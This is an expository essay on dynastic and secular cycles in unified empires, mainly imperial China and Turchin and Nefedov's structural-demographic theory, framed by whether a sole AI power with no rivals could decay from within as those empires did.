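# Secular and dynastic cycles in unified empires, and whether a sole AI power could decay the same way

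## What it means for an empire to decay and reunite in cycles

For much of recorded history, a few large empires governed most of the people of Europe, the Middle East and Asia. Nearly all of them broke up. In some regions another empire of similar size replaced the old one, sometimes within a few years, and in others none ever did. China is the standard example of repeated reunification. Between 221 BCE, when the kingdom of Qin conquered the last of its rivals, and 1912, when the last emperor abdicated, one ruling house after another united the country and then lost it. The periods of division in between lasted from a few years to almost three centuries.

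Two accounts of this pattern are well known. Chinese historians wrote of a dynastic cycle, in which a ruling family wins the Mandate of Heaven (divine approval to rule), prospers, grows corrupt and loses the throne to another. Peter Turchin, a population ecologist who turned to history, and the historian Sergey Nefedov proposed secular cycles, which are century-long swings between order and disorder in farming societies that they trace to population, elites and state finance. Each account makes several claims, and much of the argument over them comes from people accepting or rejecting all the claims together.

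### What counts as a unified empire

Historians do not agree on what an empire is. Pines, Biran and Rüpke review the rival definitions in *Empires and Their Space* and find that some cover almost every large state before modern times. They settle on "world empires", which dominated the world they knew, turned competitors into provinces or tributaries, and had rulers who claimed to stand above all other monarchs. They also mention that the political scientist Herfried Münkler proposes reserving the word for states that have risen and declined at least once and then begun to rise again. Under his definition, a state would have to go through a cycle to count as an empire. This would exclude Qin, which lasted only from 221 to 207 BCE but, as Pines and colleagues point out, had influence far beyond its lifespan.

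The historian Walter Scheidel, in *Escape from Rome* (2019), counts an empire as unified for as long as no openly independent state has appeared on its territory. He measures its dominance by the share of the region's people it ruled, because land area can mislead. In 1815, for example, Russia held half of Europe's land but only a quarter of its people. By this measure, Rome governed more than 80 percent of Europe's population at its height, and no later power got much beyond 20 percent. The figures are rough, often little better than guesses, but it is hard to imagine an error large enough to close that gap.

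Under Scheidel's rule, an empire still counts as unified when its governors keep the taxes and ignore the emperor's orders, as long as none of them declares independence. An empire can therefore decay very far before it stops counting as unified, and the date of its break-up marks the end of that decay rather than the beginning.

For China, the territory in question is China proper, the farming zone. *Unified China and Divided Europe* (Ko, Koyama and Sng, 2018) sets its borders at the Pacific, the forests of Indochina, the Himalayas and neighbouring ranges, and the Great Wall. It covers about 2.8 million square kilometres, slightly more than western Europe. Tibet, Mongolia and Xinjiang lie outside it, so losing them does not count as disunity.

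### Three separate claims

Talk of empires that rise and fall in cycles usually contains three claims:

- Unified empires weaken from internal causes, meaning causes that the society's own working produces, such as feuds within the elite or a treasury that cannot pay its soldiers.
- The weakening recurs at a roughly regular interval.
- Unity returns. After a period of divided or absent central rule (an interregnum) the region comes back under a single power, which is what reconsolidation means.

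Internal decay, reunification and a regular cycle can each occur without the others. In an essay on the end of the western Roman and Han Chinese empires, Scheidel finds similar internal decay in both. The elite accumulated wealth and power, and large armed groups emerged that no central authority could control. A cooling climate may have made matters worse in both places. China reunited and western Europe did not, so the way an empire decays is a poor guide to what follows. In *Escape from Rome*, Scheidel finds the fall of Rome less interesting than why nothing like it ever came back, since every empire that did not become a nation state eventually fell apart. Their eventual collapse is not evidence of a regular cycle either, because it could come after fifteen years or five hundred.

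Population cycles can occur without an empire. *Long-Term Population Cycles in Human Societies* (Turchin 2009) uses estimates from a historical atlas in which the populations of Spain and the Czech and Slovak lands both peak around 1300 and again around 1600, though no single state ruled all of Europe. A downswing also does not have to break up an empire. Turchin reports a survey by the archaeologist Tamara Lewit, who calculated the share of excavated settlements in the western Roman Empire that were inhabited in each period. That share went through two large swings between the first century BCE and the fifth century CE, and the empire survived the slump in the middle by roughly two hundred years. The index is crude and exaggerates the fall if small villages emptied first, but the slump fits what historians know of the third century.

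An empire can also be reunited without having decayed internally. The Jurchen, invaders from the north-east, took northern China from the Song dynasty in 1127, and the Mongols then conquered both north and south, finishing in 1279. Historians can argue about how decayed the Song state was, but even if it was sound and simply lost to better cavalry, China was still reunited.

The remaining combination is a regular interval with an external cause, such as drought or invasion. Ko and colleagues treat the attacks of steppe nomads on China, which averaged about two and a half per decade from 220 BCE to 1839, as largely external because drought on the grasslands drove many of them. If droughts recurred at regular intervals, dynasties might fall at regular intervals too, without any internal decay.

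Internal and external causes of collapse are hard to separate, however. *Population Dynamics and Internal Warfare* (Turchin and Korotayev, 2006) includes revolts, civil wars and state collapse in its model but leaves out foreign war, on the grounds that farming empires usually fought abroad with small professional armies, so the damage fell on the borderlands. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but a later essay, *The Great Escape* (Turchin, 2020), argues that a large, rich empire gave nomadic herders a reason to unite into confederations that could raid it or extort from it, and that their pressure in turn pushed farmers into larger states. If this is right, an invasion that looks like bad luck is partly a late consequence of the empire's own unity. Many collapses also have both kinds of cause, as when a drought becomes a famine because officials have sold the grain that would have fed people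 through it.

### What makes a true cycle

A true cycle needs delayed feedback. Success creates the conditions that later undo it, but for a long time those conditions are harmless or even helpful.

In producing cycles, the delay in a feedback matters more than the feedback itself. Turchin explains why with two cases from animal ecology. In a territorial species, surplus animals have nowhere to live once every territory has an owner. They breed little and die early, so growth stops at once and the population settles at a steady level. When prey become plentiful, by contrast, their predators start to multiply, but the prey keep increasing until there are enough predators to matter. After the prey collapse, the remaining predators keep prey numbers down until they starve, and only then can the prey recover. Both populations overshoot because each responds late to the other, so they oscillate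 without any outside cause.

An empire can take the place of the prey in this comparison. Peace lets its population grow, and for several generations everyone benefits because there are more taxpayers, more recruits and more farmland in use. Land becomes scarce only later, when the larger population already exists and the state has committed to the spending it requires. After the collapse, the trouble also outlasts its cause, because armed bands do not go home as soon as land is plentiful again.

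In the simple models that Turchin relies on, delayed feedback produces cycles that last six to about fifteen generations. With a human generation of 20 to 30 years, that means 120 to 450 years, and most likely 200 to 300. This rules out thirty-year cycles, but the range is so wide that a handful of dynasties would probably fall within it.

Delay also makes a cycle hard to see in the evidence. Turchin and Korotayev illustrate this with a caterpillar that eats larch needles in the Swiss Alps. Its numbers rise and fall every eight or nine years, and the parasitic wasps that kill it follow the same cycle about two years later. A model based on the wasps accounts for almost 95 percent of the variation in caterpillar numbers, yet a year-by-year comparison of the two populations shows only a weak, negative correlation. A historian who checks whether crowded decades were also violent may likewise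 find nothing, even if crowding drove the violence. This is a fair point, but it could become an excuse for any failed test. Turchin and Korotayev avoid that by predicting instead that violence should grow fastest when population is high, and that population should shrink when violence is high.

An empire that can both break up and re-form must alternate between unity and division, so the alternation alone is not enough to show a cycle. It would appear even if each dynasty fell for unrelated reasons, one to a child emperor and a scheming regent, the next to a plague, another to an unusually gifted enemy. Evidence of a cycle rather than a string of accidents would be some regularity in the intervals, a risk of collapse that grows as the empire ages, or the same strains building up before each collapse.

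A cycle differs from a one-way decline in what follows the collapse. In a cycle, the collapse removes its own causes: fewer people share the land, many of the quarrelling nobles are dead, and the next founder starts under less pressure. In a one-way decline, those causes persist, or they are removed but the large state does not return. After Rome fell, Western Europe eventually surpassed its earlier population and wealth, but the empire was not restored.

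### China's unified dynasties and the gaps between them

The table dates each dynasty by the period when it controlled China proper. Several therefore begin later than in textbooks, because new dynasties commonly proclaimed themselves before they had defeated all their rivals. The Qing, for instance, took their dynastic name in 1636, entered Beijing in 1644 and were still fighting Ming loyalists on the mainland in 1662.

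| Dynasty | Unified rule | Division that followed | Where "unified" is open to dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin | 221–207 BCE | Civil war, 207–202 BCE | Little disputed |
| Han (Western and Eastern) | 202 BCE–220 CE | Three Kingdoms, 220–280 | A usurper's Xin dynasty and civil war interrupted Han rule from 9 to 25 CE; warlords held the provinces from about 190 |
| Western Jin | 280–316 | Sixteen Kingdoms, then Northern and Southern dynasties, 316–589 | Breakaway states existed from 304 |
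| Sui | 589–618 | Civil war, 618 to about 628 | Rebels held much of the country by 617 |
| Tang | About 628–907 | Five Dynasties and Ten Kingdoms, 907–979 | After the An Lushan rebellion (755–763) many governors obeyed the court in name only |
| Northern Song | 979–1127 | Jin in the north, Southern Song in the south, 1127–1279 | The Liao and Western Xia states held parts of the north; some historians deny that the Song unified China at all |
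| Yuan | 1279–1368 | None of any length | Rebel states existed from the 1350s |
| Ming | 1368–1644 | Ming–Qing wars, 1644–1662 | Sichuan held out until 1371 and Yunnan until about 1382 |
| Qing | 1662–1912 | No later dynasty | Ming loyalists kept Taiwan until 1683; the Taiping rebels ran their own state on the Yangtze from 1853 to 1864 |

China was often divided. Ko and colleagues count 1,008 years of rule by a single authority between the years 0 and 1800, or 56 percent of the period. In their longer series, from 220 BCE to 1839, a single regime ruled in 59 percent of the decades.

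The spans of unity also look irregular at first sight. The Tang, Ming and Qing each held the country for 250 to 280 years, close to what a delayed feedback should produce, but the Qin lasted 14 years, the Sui 29 and the Western Jin 36. A defender of regular cycles can reasonably treat the Qin as a false start for the Han and the Sui as one for the Tang, but makes that choice already knowing the dates. Population doesn't match the dynasties one for one either. In the series that Turchin uses, the Western Han, the Eastern Han, the Sui and the Tang each have a separate peak, at 50 to 60 million people. The depth of the troughs between them is uncertain, because a government that loses control of a province also stops counting its households.

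The doubtful status of the Northern Song affects Turchin's claim that China's periods of fragmentation grew shorter over time. If the Song count as unifiers, the claim is roughly right, because no later division lasted as long as that of 316 to 589, and the last two changes of dynasty left hardly any gap. If they do not count, China was divided for 372 years, from 907 to 1279. That is the longest gap in the table, and the shortening begins only with the Mongols.

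### Why the question comes up for AI

When a state declines, the consequences usually come from outside. The philosopher Nick Bostrom lists them in *What is a Singleton?* (2005): competitors overtake it, neighbours invade or intervene, its people emigrate, and foreign ideas and examples encourage reform or revolution. A power with no rivals would face none of these. Bostrom thought that a decisive lead in AI could create such a power, because whoever held the lead could stop everyone else from catching up. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill includes a global concentration of power, and institutions enforced by advanced AI, among the developments that could shape the future for an extremely long time, though he is not very confident that they will occur. Because no outsider could balance such a power, internal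 decay would be one of the few things that could end its rule. The great unified empires are the closest precedents, though not very close ones, because all of them had neighbours.

A sole AI power is one that no rival can defeat. It could be a single AI system whose copies run on many machines, or several different AI systems that rule together, either by agreement or because none can remove the others. It could also be a human government in which people hold the highest offices while AI does the administration, policing and fighting.

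A sole AI power is a weaker idea than Bostrom's singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. Bostrom defines a singleton as able to prevent any threat to its supremacy, including internal threats, whereas a sole AI power only has to be safe from rivals. Whether it could also keep order within itself is an open question. Even of a singleton, Bostrom says only that it "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies became good enough to stop challengers from arising inside it.

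## The Chinese dynastic cycle as doctrine and as explanation

### The Mandate of Heaven

The idea of the dynastic cycle began as a justification for conquest. In about 1045 BCE the Zhou, a people from the western border of the Shang kingdom, overthrew the Shang and had to explain why anyone should obey them. They said that Heaven, a power over the whole world rather than a personal god, grants one family a mandate to rule and withdraws it when that family misbehaves.

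*Numerous Officers*, a chapter of the ancient *Book of Documents* (translated by James Legge, Chinese Text Project), contains an early statement of the claim. The duke of Zhou, regent for the young king, was addressing officials of the defeated Shang dynasty, whom he had moved to a new city. He told them that the Zhou had never coveted the throne. Heaven had once taken the mandate from the Xia dynasty, whose last king was idle and dissolute, and given it to the founder of the Shang. Now the last Shang king had behaved in the same way, and the mandate had passed to the Zhou. The officials objected that the Shang had given the defeated Xia officials posts at court. The duke answered that he employed only the virtuous and that Heaven had decreed their exclusion from office. If they disobeyed, they would lose their lands and suffer bodily punishment.

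In this speech, every Shang king from the founder to the last but one is virtuous, and a single bad king then brings ruin, so there is no slow decay. Since nothing in the early success leads to the later vice, the doctrine has no delayed feedback and gives no reason to expect dynasties to fall at regular intervals. The evidence for it is also thin. Eno (2016) points out in the introduction to *Mencius* that the historical status of the Xia is unclear, and that the Zhou themselves wrote the accounts in which the last Shang king is a bestial tyrant.

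The Confucian philosopher Mencius, who lived from about 380 to 300 BCE, added a mechanism. In the Chinese Text Project's *Li Lou I*, a chapter of the book that bears his name, he says that the last Xia and Shang kings lost the throne because they had lost the people's hearts. He says a cruel king drives his subjects towards the kinder rival who will replace him, as an otter drives fish into deep water. In the Chinese Text Project's *Liang Hui Wang II*, a king asks Mencius whether a minister may kill his sovereign. Mencius replies that the last Shang king had forfeited that title by his crimes and was a mere fellow when he was killed.

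The same chapter has an example that does not involve Heaven. A duke complained that 33 of his officers had died in a border fight while the common people stood by. Mencius replied that the people were retaliating for the famine years, when thousands of them had starved or fled while the duke's granaries were full and no official had told him.

Mencius also thought that history alternated between order and confusion. The Chinese Text Project's *Teng Wen Gong II* contains his list of these periods, from a legendary flood to his own disordered times. Elsewhere he expects a true king about every five hundred years and says that the next one is overdue. A few partly mythical ages cannot establish such an interval. Still, by his time two of the three claims in the dynastic cycle, internal decay and the return of good rule, were in place, and his five-hundred-year interval was a start on the third.

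### The official histories

Later historians turned the doctrine into a way of organising the past. Sima Qian, writing around 100 BCE, had told one continuous story from legendary times to his own. In the first century CE, Ban Gu instead limited his *Book of Han* to a single dynasty, and this became the model. The Tang government took over the writing of history and commissioned works on the regimes between the Han and itself. In each work, a state rose through its founder's virtue and fell through its last ruler's vices. Later dynasties continued the practice, including the Mongol Yuan, which compiled the history of the Song, and the Manchu Qing, which compiled that of the Ming.

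The government that wrote a dynasty's history had usually gained from its fall. If the last emperor had been a decent man with bad luck, the new rulers would have looked like usurpers. Accounts of depravity at the end of a dynasty are therefore poor evidence of internal decay, because the compilers would probably have reported depravity whether or not it occurred.

They could also move the blame when it suited the new rulers. The Qing maintained that peasant rebels had destroyed the Ming and that they themselves had only defeated the rebels and restored order. They did not need to discredit the last Ming emperor, who had died when the rebels took his capital. Their *Ming History*, finished in 1739, endorses the view that the dynasty was really lost under his grandfather, the Wanli emperor, during whose reign the Manchus first went to war with the Ming.

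The doctrine also required exactly one rightful dynasty at any time, even when China was divided. The Song had taken power from the last of five short-lived northern regimes, so the Song official Xue Juzheng, writing in the 970s, had to trace the mandate through all five. He did so even though none of them had ruled the whole country and the founder of the first was notoriously brutal. The neat succession of dynasties is partly the product of such decisions.

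Tax quotas, household counts and drought reports are more reliable evidence than character sketches, because the compilers took them from the fallen dynasty's archives and had less reason to change them. But the local officials who first supplied the figures had their own reasons to misreport them, as the Ming registers show.

### From virtue to the tax registers

In the twentieth century, historians looked for causes of the dynastic cycle that did not depend on anyone's virtue. Edwin Reischauer and John K. Fairbank were among those who explained it in material terms. A generation of American students learned the subject from their textbook, *East Asia: The Great Tradition* (1960).

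A new dynasty inherits a country that civil war has partly emptied. Land is plentiful, many of the old landlords are dead or ruined, and the founder's officials survey the fields and register the households. Revenue is good and there are few demands on it. Peace then allows the population to grow, and spending rises on palaces, frontier garrisons and the emperor's growing number of relatives.

Meanwhile, land disappears from the tax rolls. Officials and their families have exemptions, and rich landowners bribe clerks to leave some of their fields off the register. Small farmers sign their land over to a powerful neighbour and become his tenants, because his rent is lower than the tax. The district's quota stays the same, so the farmers still on the register have to cover the difference. If a hundred equal households owe a hundred ounces of silver and thirty drop out, the other seventy owe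 1.43 ounces each instead of one. Once half have dropped out, the burden has doubled. Each departure gives the remaining households a stronger reason to leave, so the process speeds up.

The government eventually runs short of money and neglects whatever can wait a year, such as restocking granaries, repairing dykes and paying soldiers. A bad harvest then causes a famine that full granaries would have prevented. The hungry revolt, unpaid troops join them or refuse to fight, and the war that follows destroys many of the great estates along with the registers. The winner carries out a new survey, and the cycle begins again.

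This version has the delayed feedback that the Zhou doctrine lacks. The peace that makes a dynasty rich also produces privileged families who, over generations, deprive it of revenue. An honest and hard-working emperor could inherit the same registers and fall in the same way. But nothing in this account implies that the process should take two hundred years rather than eighty or four hundred, and a government that completed a thorough new survey halfway through could return the process to an earlier stage.

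### The late Ming

The Ming dynasty went through most of these steps. Its founder, a peasant's son who had led a rebel army, registered about 60 million people by 1393. The official count in 1620 was only a little over 50 million, although the real population had probably at least doubled. Local officials were reluctant to report people because they would then have to collect tax from them.

The founder's male descendants all drew stipends, and their number grew every generation. In 1562 the censor Lin Run calculated that the princely households were due 8.53 million *shi* of grain a year (a *shi* was about a hundred litres), more than twice the 4 million that went to the capital. Zhang Juzheng, who ran the government from 1572 to 1582 while the Wanli emperor was young, tried to reverse the fiscal decline. He ordered a new land survey and extended a reform known as the Single Whip, which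 merged many labour duties and small taxes into one payment in silver. After his death the court disgraced him, and enforcement slackened.

War with the Manchus broke out in 1618. To pay for it, the court added a surcharge on all registered land, and by 1639 it was collecting three such surcharges. Land that owners had hidden escaped all three. In 1629 the court also cut the government courier service to save money. Li Zicheng, from the poor north-western province of Shaanxi, was by the usual account one of the men who lost their jobs. Drought had just struck Shaanxi, and soldiers who were owed back pay were joining the bandits there. After 1637 drought spread across northern China, and epidemics followed. In April 1644 Li took Beijing and the last Ming emperor hanged himself. About six weeks later, the Ming general Wu Sangui joined forces with the Manchus and they drove Li out.

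The outdated registers, idle princes and unpaid soldiers all fit the material account. The drought does not, and the Manchu war fits only partly, since sounder finances would have made the war easier to pay for but would not have prevented it. Even the dykes fit awkwardly, because the worst flood of these years, which destroyed Kaifeng in 1642, came from a dyke that men broke on purpose while Li was besieging the city. The Ming case shows how fiscal decay left a government unable to survive shocks, but it cannot show that decay alone would have brought the government down, or when.

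### What the objections leave standing

Fairbank himself did not trust the idea much. The 1960 textbook calls the dynastic cycle "a major block to the understanding of the fundamental dynamics of Chinese history". He kept it only as a rather superficial political pattern on top of deeper changes in technology, the economy and society. China did not return to its starting point, as a cycle would. The Song had printed books, paper money and great trading cities unknown to the Han, and the Qing came to rule about five times as many people as the Han.

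Morris Rossabi, in *A History of China* (2013), objects that the cycle leads historians to overrate emperors and their courts. It also leads them to treat periods without a strong dynasty as gaps, although much happened in them. Buddhism, for instance, took root in China largely during the long division after the Han.

These objections refute the cycle as a summary of Chinese history, and they make it unwise to infer a decline in society from a decline at court. They weaken the fiscal argument much less, because it concerns the state's control of its revenue and can be true while the economy is booming. A boom may even make the problem worse by enriching the families who are best at avoiding tax. The fiscal argument remains a plausible account of how a unified government can weaken from within, but it does not include the cycle's moral story or a timetable.

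### Strong states and safe emperors

In *The Rise and Fall of Imperial China*, the political scientist Yuhua Wang (2022) gives a rival account of internal decay, in which the state grows weak because its rulers protect themselves. He calls their problem the sovereign's dilemma. An elite united enough to build a strong state can also depose the emperor. An emperor who wants to survive therefore does better to divide the elite, even though this leaves him with a weaker government.

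In his account, the Tang had a strong state but insecure emperors. A few hundred intermarried noble clans dominated the government, and coups toppled five of the last twelve emperors. The rebel Huang Chao destroyed this aristocracy in the late ninth century. The Song emperors replaced it with officials chosen by examination, who came from scattered local families and had trouble uniting against the throne.

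Wang (2019), in *China's State Development in Comparative Historical Perspective*, explains why such men would also oppose a strong state. Families need protection from bandits, floods and lawsuits, which they can buy from the state with taxes or provide themselves. A private garrison costs about the same for each district it covers, while the state's cost per district falls as it covers more. A clan with relatives across the empire therefore gains from a strong state, but a clan whose relatives all live in one county can hire its own guards for less, so it opposes taxes.

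His main example is the reform that the Song emperor Shenzong and his minister Wang Anshi began in 1069. Steppe powers threatened the northern border, and defence had taken more than 80 percent of the state's income in 1065. The reformers surveyed land to tax owners who had hidden it, and tried to build a national army. A senior official advised Shenzong to keep men of differing opinions in office so that none of them would dare to do wrong. Shenzong took the advice, which strengthened his control over his ministers but sabotaged his reform. Opponents of the reform abolished what was left of it after he died in 1085, and the Song lost the north in 1127.

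Under this theory, problems carry over from one dynasty to the next. Wang estimates that the state took more than 15 percent of the economy in tax in the early Song and only about 1 percent under the Qing, three changes of dynasty later. This was a long, one-way decline that spanned several dynasties. The low Qing figure also complicates the textbook picture of peasants crushed by tax. With so little tax collected in total, the burden could have been crushing only if it fell on those least able to pay, or if much of what they paid never reached the treasury.

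In a review of Wang's *The Rise and Fall of Imperial China*, the historian Nicolas Tackett (2024) agrees that family networks matter but finds a serious error in the Tang data. Wang places the relatives of Tang officials all over the empire. Tackett checked a sample and found that Wang had listed many relatives where their clan originated, sometimes generations after it had left. For example, one official's in-laws appear in a northern county, though at least 36 members of their clan were buried in Luoyang, one of the two capitals. If the great families lived around the capitals, they can't have supported a strong state in order to protect relatives in the provinces.

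Tackett also doubts that the later state was weak, since the Qing built one of the largest land empires in history in the eighteenth century. He thinks local elites ran their own defence and welfare, which let the government manage on small revenues, much as states or cantons do in a federal system. A falling tax share could then reflect delegation rather than decay. But he also reports Wang's finding that prefectures that produced more major officials took longer to adopt the Single Whip, which supports the older fiscal story. Rich prefectures may also have had more complicated taxes to merge, but the result is what one would expect if well-connected families were delaying reform.

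### Did emperors become safer?

Wang's theory holds only if emperors became safer as the state grew weaker. *Ruler Survival in China, Europe, and the Islamic World*, an unsigned comparison of the available datasets, calculates averages by period from his published figures.

| Period | Rulers counted | Average reign (years) | Deposed by elites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Han | 14 | 17.1 | 7% |
| Eastern Han | 12 | 15.9 | 17% |
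| Tang | 23 | 13.8 | 30% |
| Northern Song | 20 | 23.2 | 0% |
| Southern Song | 24 | 17.2 | 21% |
| Yuan | 9 | 8.9 | 22% |
| Ming | 18 | 18.2 | 0% |
| Qing | 9 | 28.7 | 11% |

Emperors were clearly safer after the Tang than during it. But Ming emperors lasted on average only about a year longer than Western Han emperors had some fifteen centuries earlier, so the Tang may be the exception that needs explaining. The Song had nine emperors in each of its two periods, but both Song rows contain more rulers than that, so they must include rulers of rival states. The zero for the Ming is also questionable, because in 1457 a group of officers and officials broke into the palace and put a former emperor back on the throne in place of his brother, which most people would call a deposition by elites.

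Other data give even less support to a long-run trend. The comparison reproduces a chart by the economic historians Zhiwu Chen and Zhan Lin in which the length of Chinese reigns varies widely without rising over the centuries. In another chart it reproduces, the rate at which rulers were killed fell in both China and Europe after about 700. This is a problem for the sovereign's dilemma as a general law, because by 1800 England taxed 15 to 20 percent of its economy and its kings were quite safe. The trade-off may hold only where a ruler has no parliament or other means of coming to terms with the elite.

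The evidence on what threatened rulers is firmer. Wang's *What Can the Chinese Communist Party Learn from Chinese Emperors?* counts 282 emperors, of whom 152 died naturally in office. Members of the elite murdered, deposed or otherwise forced out 76, civil wars removed 32 and foreign wars only 7. *A Quantitative History of Regicide in China* (Chen and Lin, 2026) covers 1,948 rulers of 448 states. Almost 36 percent of them, about 700, died unnaturally, and peasant uprisings accounted for only 1.4 percent of the killings, or about ten.

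Wang concludes that elites, not peasants, overthrew most dynasties, and says that peasant leaders such as Li Zicheng never seized the crown. But Li did proclaim himself emperor in Beijing, a day before he fled, and the founder of the Ming was born a peasant. More importantly, the person who kills or replaces an emperor may not be the one who ruined his government. Huang Chao never founded a lasting dynasty, but by Wang's own account his revolt destroyed the class that had run the Tang state. A peasant revolt could wreck a dynasty even if a general or governor then took the throne.

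Wang also counts 49 dynasties, many of them regional, with an average length of 70 years. They ranged from less than a year to the Tang's 289 years, a spread too wide to support a regular interval.

### Mao's answer and Xi's

The dynastic cycle is still an issue in Chinese politics. In 1945 Huang Yanpei, a member of the China Democratic League, visited the Communists' wartime base and asked Mao Zedong how his party would avoid the fate of the dynasties. Mao answered that it had found a new path, democracy, and that the government would not slacken as long as the people supervised it. After the Communists took power in 1949, they considered the question settled, because in their theory such cycles belonged to feudal societies. The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 reopened the question. Wang Junwei, a scholar at the party's history institute, has described the Soviet case as a painful lesson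 that the party had not yet escaped the cycle.

Xi Jinping's remedy is "self-revolution", in which the party is meant to find and remove its own corruption. A 2021 party resolution called this the second answer to the cycle, after Mao's. In 2022 Xi compared it to killing viruses and building up immunity, and said it should keep the party from collapsing when its leaders die. In Mao's answer, at least as he stated it, people outside the government notice the decay and can object, which is close to what Mencius told the duke with the full granaries. Self-revolution instead relies on the decaying organisation to detect its own decay, using inspectors whose careers depend on the people they inspect.

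Wang thinks the party worries too much about foreign influence and street protests and too little about its own elite, which the anti-corruption campaign has unsettled. He also found that emperors who had named a successor were 64 percent less likely to be deposed than those who had not, which suggests another danger, because nobody knew who would succeed Xi when Wang wrote.

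## How a secular cycle works: population, elites and the state

The fiscal account of the dynastic cycle does not explain how long the cycle should take, or why well-off families would lead revolts against a state that had served them well. Structural-demographic theory tries to explain both by adding two slowly changing quantities, the size of the population and the number of people who expect elite positions. The sociologist Jack Goldstone published the theory in 1991 to explain revolutions. *Secular Cycles* (Turchin and Nefedov 2009) extended it to whole cycles, including the recovery after a collapse, and applied it to eight periods of English, French, Roman and Russian history.

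### Goldstone's question

Goldstone (2017), in *Demographic Structural Theory*, recalls that as a graduate student in the 1970s he wanted to know how governments with armies, bureaucracies and great wealth could lose control of their countries. A strike or palace coup has one main conflict, but in a revolution many break out together, as elites fight the state and one another, peasants fight landlords, and workers fight employers. The great revolts came in clusters, one in the mid-seventeenth century across Europe, the Ottoman Empire and China, and another in the decades around 1800. Bad luck could produce an occasional revolution, but neither bad luck nor one ruler's foolishness could explain revolts across continents at about the same time.

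Goldstone came across a possible common cause by accident. In 1978 a professor cancelled the course he was going to help teach, and the only other opening was on a course in American family demography. There he learned that the post-war baby boom had increased demand for housing, university places and jobs, and had strained the government's budget. He reasoned that larger and longer population growth would have hit a farming economy much harder. When he collected population estimates, he found substantial growth in the half-century before every major revolution or rebellion between 1500 and 1900, and almost none in the calm periods, roughly 1450 to 1550 and 1660 to 1760. The second calm period does not fit China, where Turchin dates a single phase of growth from 1650 to 1850.

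Theda Skocpol, a scholar of revolutions on Goldstone's dissertation committee, objected that people are not passive animals who rebel when their numbers press on them. Her objection doesn't apply to Goldstone's theory, in which population growth changes prices, careers and budgets, and people then decide how to respond. Sociologists gave his 1991 book, *Revolution and Rebellion in the Early Modern World*, a major prize, but most historians rejected it. The historian Lawrence Stone wrote a damning review, although Goldstone had built partly on Stone's own earlier work on the surplus of ambitious gentlemen before the English Civil War.

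### From crowded land to a divided elite

The theory starts with a farming state at peace, whose population grows faster than its harvests. Families compete for farms and labourers compete for work, so rents rise and wages buy less food. Young people without land move to the towns, where it is easier to gather a crowd.

Landowners benefit from the same changes. They receive the higher rents, pay the lower wages and sell grain at the higher price. They can afford to raise more children, and lucky or hard-working commoners make enough money to join them. The way of life that once distinguished a great lord becomes the minimum expected of a gentleman. For a time there is enough for everyone in this growing upper class. Eventually the average share shrinks, and too many people compete for the best positions at court and in the army, the church and the administration. They gather around rival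 patrons, each of whom promises rewards he can deliver only if the others lose.

The state meanwhile needs a larger army and more officials, and everything it buys costs more. It tries to raise taxes, which both the elite and the commoners resist. Eventually it cannot pay its soldiers. Men who have failed to get a position can then lead angry commoners against a government too weak to stop them.

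A cycle needs a delay, which population and food alone don't provide because people eat less as soon as land runs short. In Turchin's version, the elite and the state create the delay. Landowners keep prospering for decades after ordinary people start to suffer, and a surplus of nobles remains after the harvest improves.

Disorder also reduces the population. People marry later in uncertain times and have fewer children. Vagrants and refugees carry disease between districts that once had little contact. Peasants cultivate only the fields near a fort or a hilltop village. A chronicle of the civil war in twelfth-century England describes almost empty villages and unharvested crops. According to *Medieval England*, a chapter of *Secular Cycles*, the crown at first collected 25 percent less tax after the war than in 1130, and royal officials reported much formerly productive land as waste.

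### The four phases

Turchin and Nefedov divide a cycle into four phases. They call the first two, when the state holds together, integrative and the last two disintegrative. "Stagflation" is a modern economic term for stagnation combined with rising prices. The last column shows how long the shortest and longest examples of each phase lasted, calculated from the dates Turchin and Nefedov use for their eight cases.

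| Phase | Population | Elites | State | Length (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion | Grows, with land to spare and good wages | Few and fairly united | Gains strength; little disorder | 70–180 |
| Stagflation | Grows slowly; wages fall and rents rise | Prosper and multiply | Costs outgrow revenue | 35–105 |
| Crisis | Falls | Too numerous; factions fight | Goes bankrupt and loses control of its army | 17–100 |
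| Depression | Stays low | Shrink through war and loss of rank | Recovers, then breaks down again | 60–88, or absent |

In a typical case, expansion lasts about a century and stagflation 50 or 60 years. The crisis that follows lasts about 40 years, and often leads to a depression of up to 90 years. Three of the eight cases, the Roman Republic and the two Russian cycles, have no separate depression. Whole cycles range from 160 years for Muscovite Russia to 335 for medieval England.

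Historians can reasonably draw the boundaries elsewhere. Alexander (2016), in *Application of Mathematical Models to English Secular Cycles*, proposes starting the medieval English cycle in 1070 instead of 1150 and ending the next one in 1690 instead of 1730. The first would then last 415 years and the second 205, which widens the difference between them from 90 years to 210. Any claim about the normal length of a cycle therefore depends a good deal on the choice of dates.

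Within the long cycle, Turchin and Nefedov also see a shorter one of 40 to 60 years, or about two generations, which they call the fathers-and-sons cycle. Turchin's explanation, as Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* describes it, resembles a model of an epidemic. Radicals win converts until the violence is so bad that many people want peace on any terms. These disillusioned moderates suppress radicalism for the rest of their lives, but their grandchildren don't remember the fighting, and radicalism can spread again. A peak in the short cycle may bring only riots or a small rebellion during an integrative phase of the long cycle, but it can bring civil war during a disintegrative phase. Rome had serious violence in 133, 91–82 and 49–27 BCE, and each outbreak was worse than the one before.

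The evidence for the shorter cycle is mixed. *A Structural-Demographic Analysis of American History* (Turchin, 2013) reports a saw-toothed pattern in the Roman and French records but none in the Chinese. The data come in 25-year steps, so the shortest wave they could show is 50 years, and random variation would also look somewhat saw-toothed. Individually dated events are better evidence. In England, baronial revolts or civil wars began in 1173, 1215, 1263 and 1321, at intervals of 42, 48 and 58 years.

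### England from 1150 to 1485

Medieval England has unusually good records of prices, rents and landed families, though it was not a unified empire. Its cycle runs between two long civil wars, the Anarchy (1138–1153) and the Wars of the Roses (1455–1485).

England had about 2 million people in 1086 and perhaps 6 million in 1300, though some historians estimate a peak of 4.25 million. The price of a quarter of wheat (about 218 kilograms) rose from 1.5 shillings in the mid-twelfth century to more than 6 shillings in the early fourteenth. In Cambridgeshire, an acre that rented for 2 to 4 pence in 1251 rented for 12 pence in 1300. Real wages were lowest in the 1310s.

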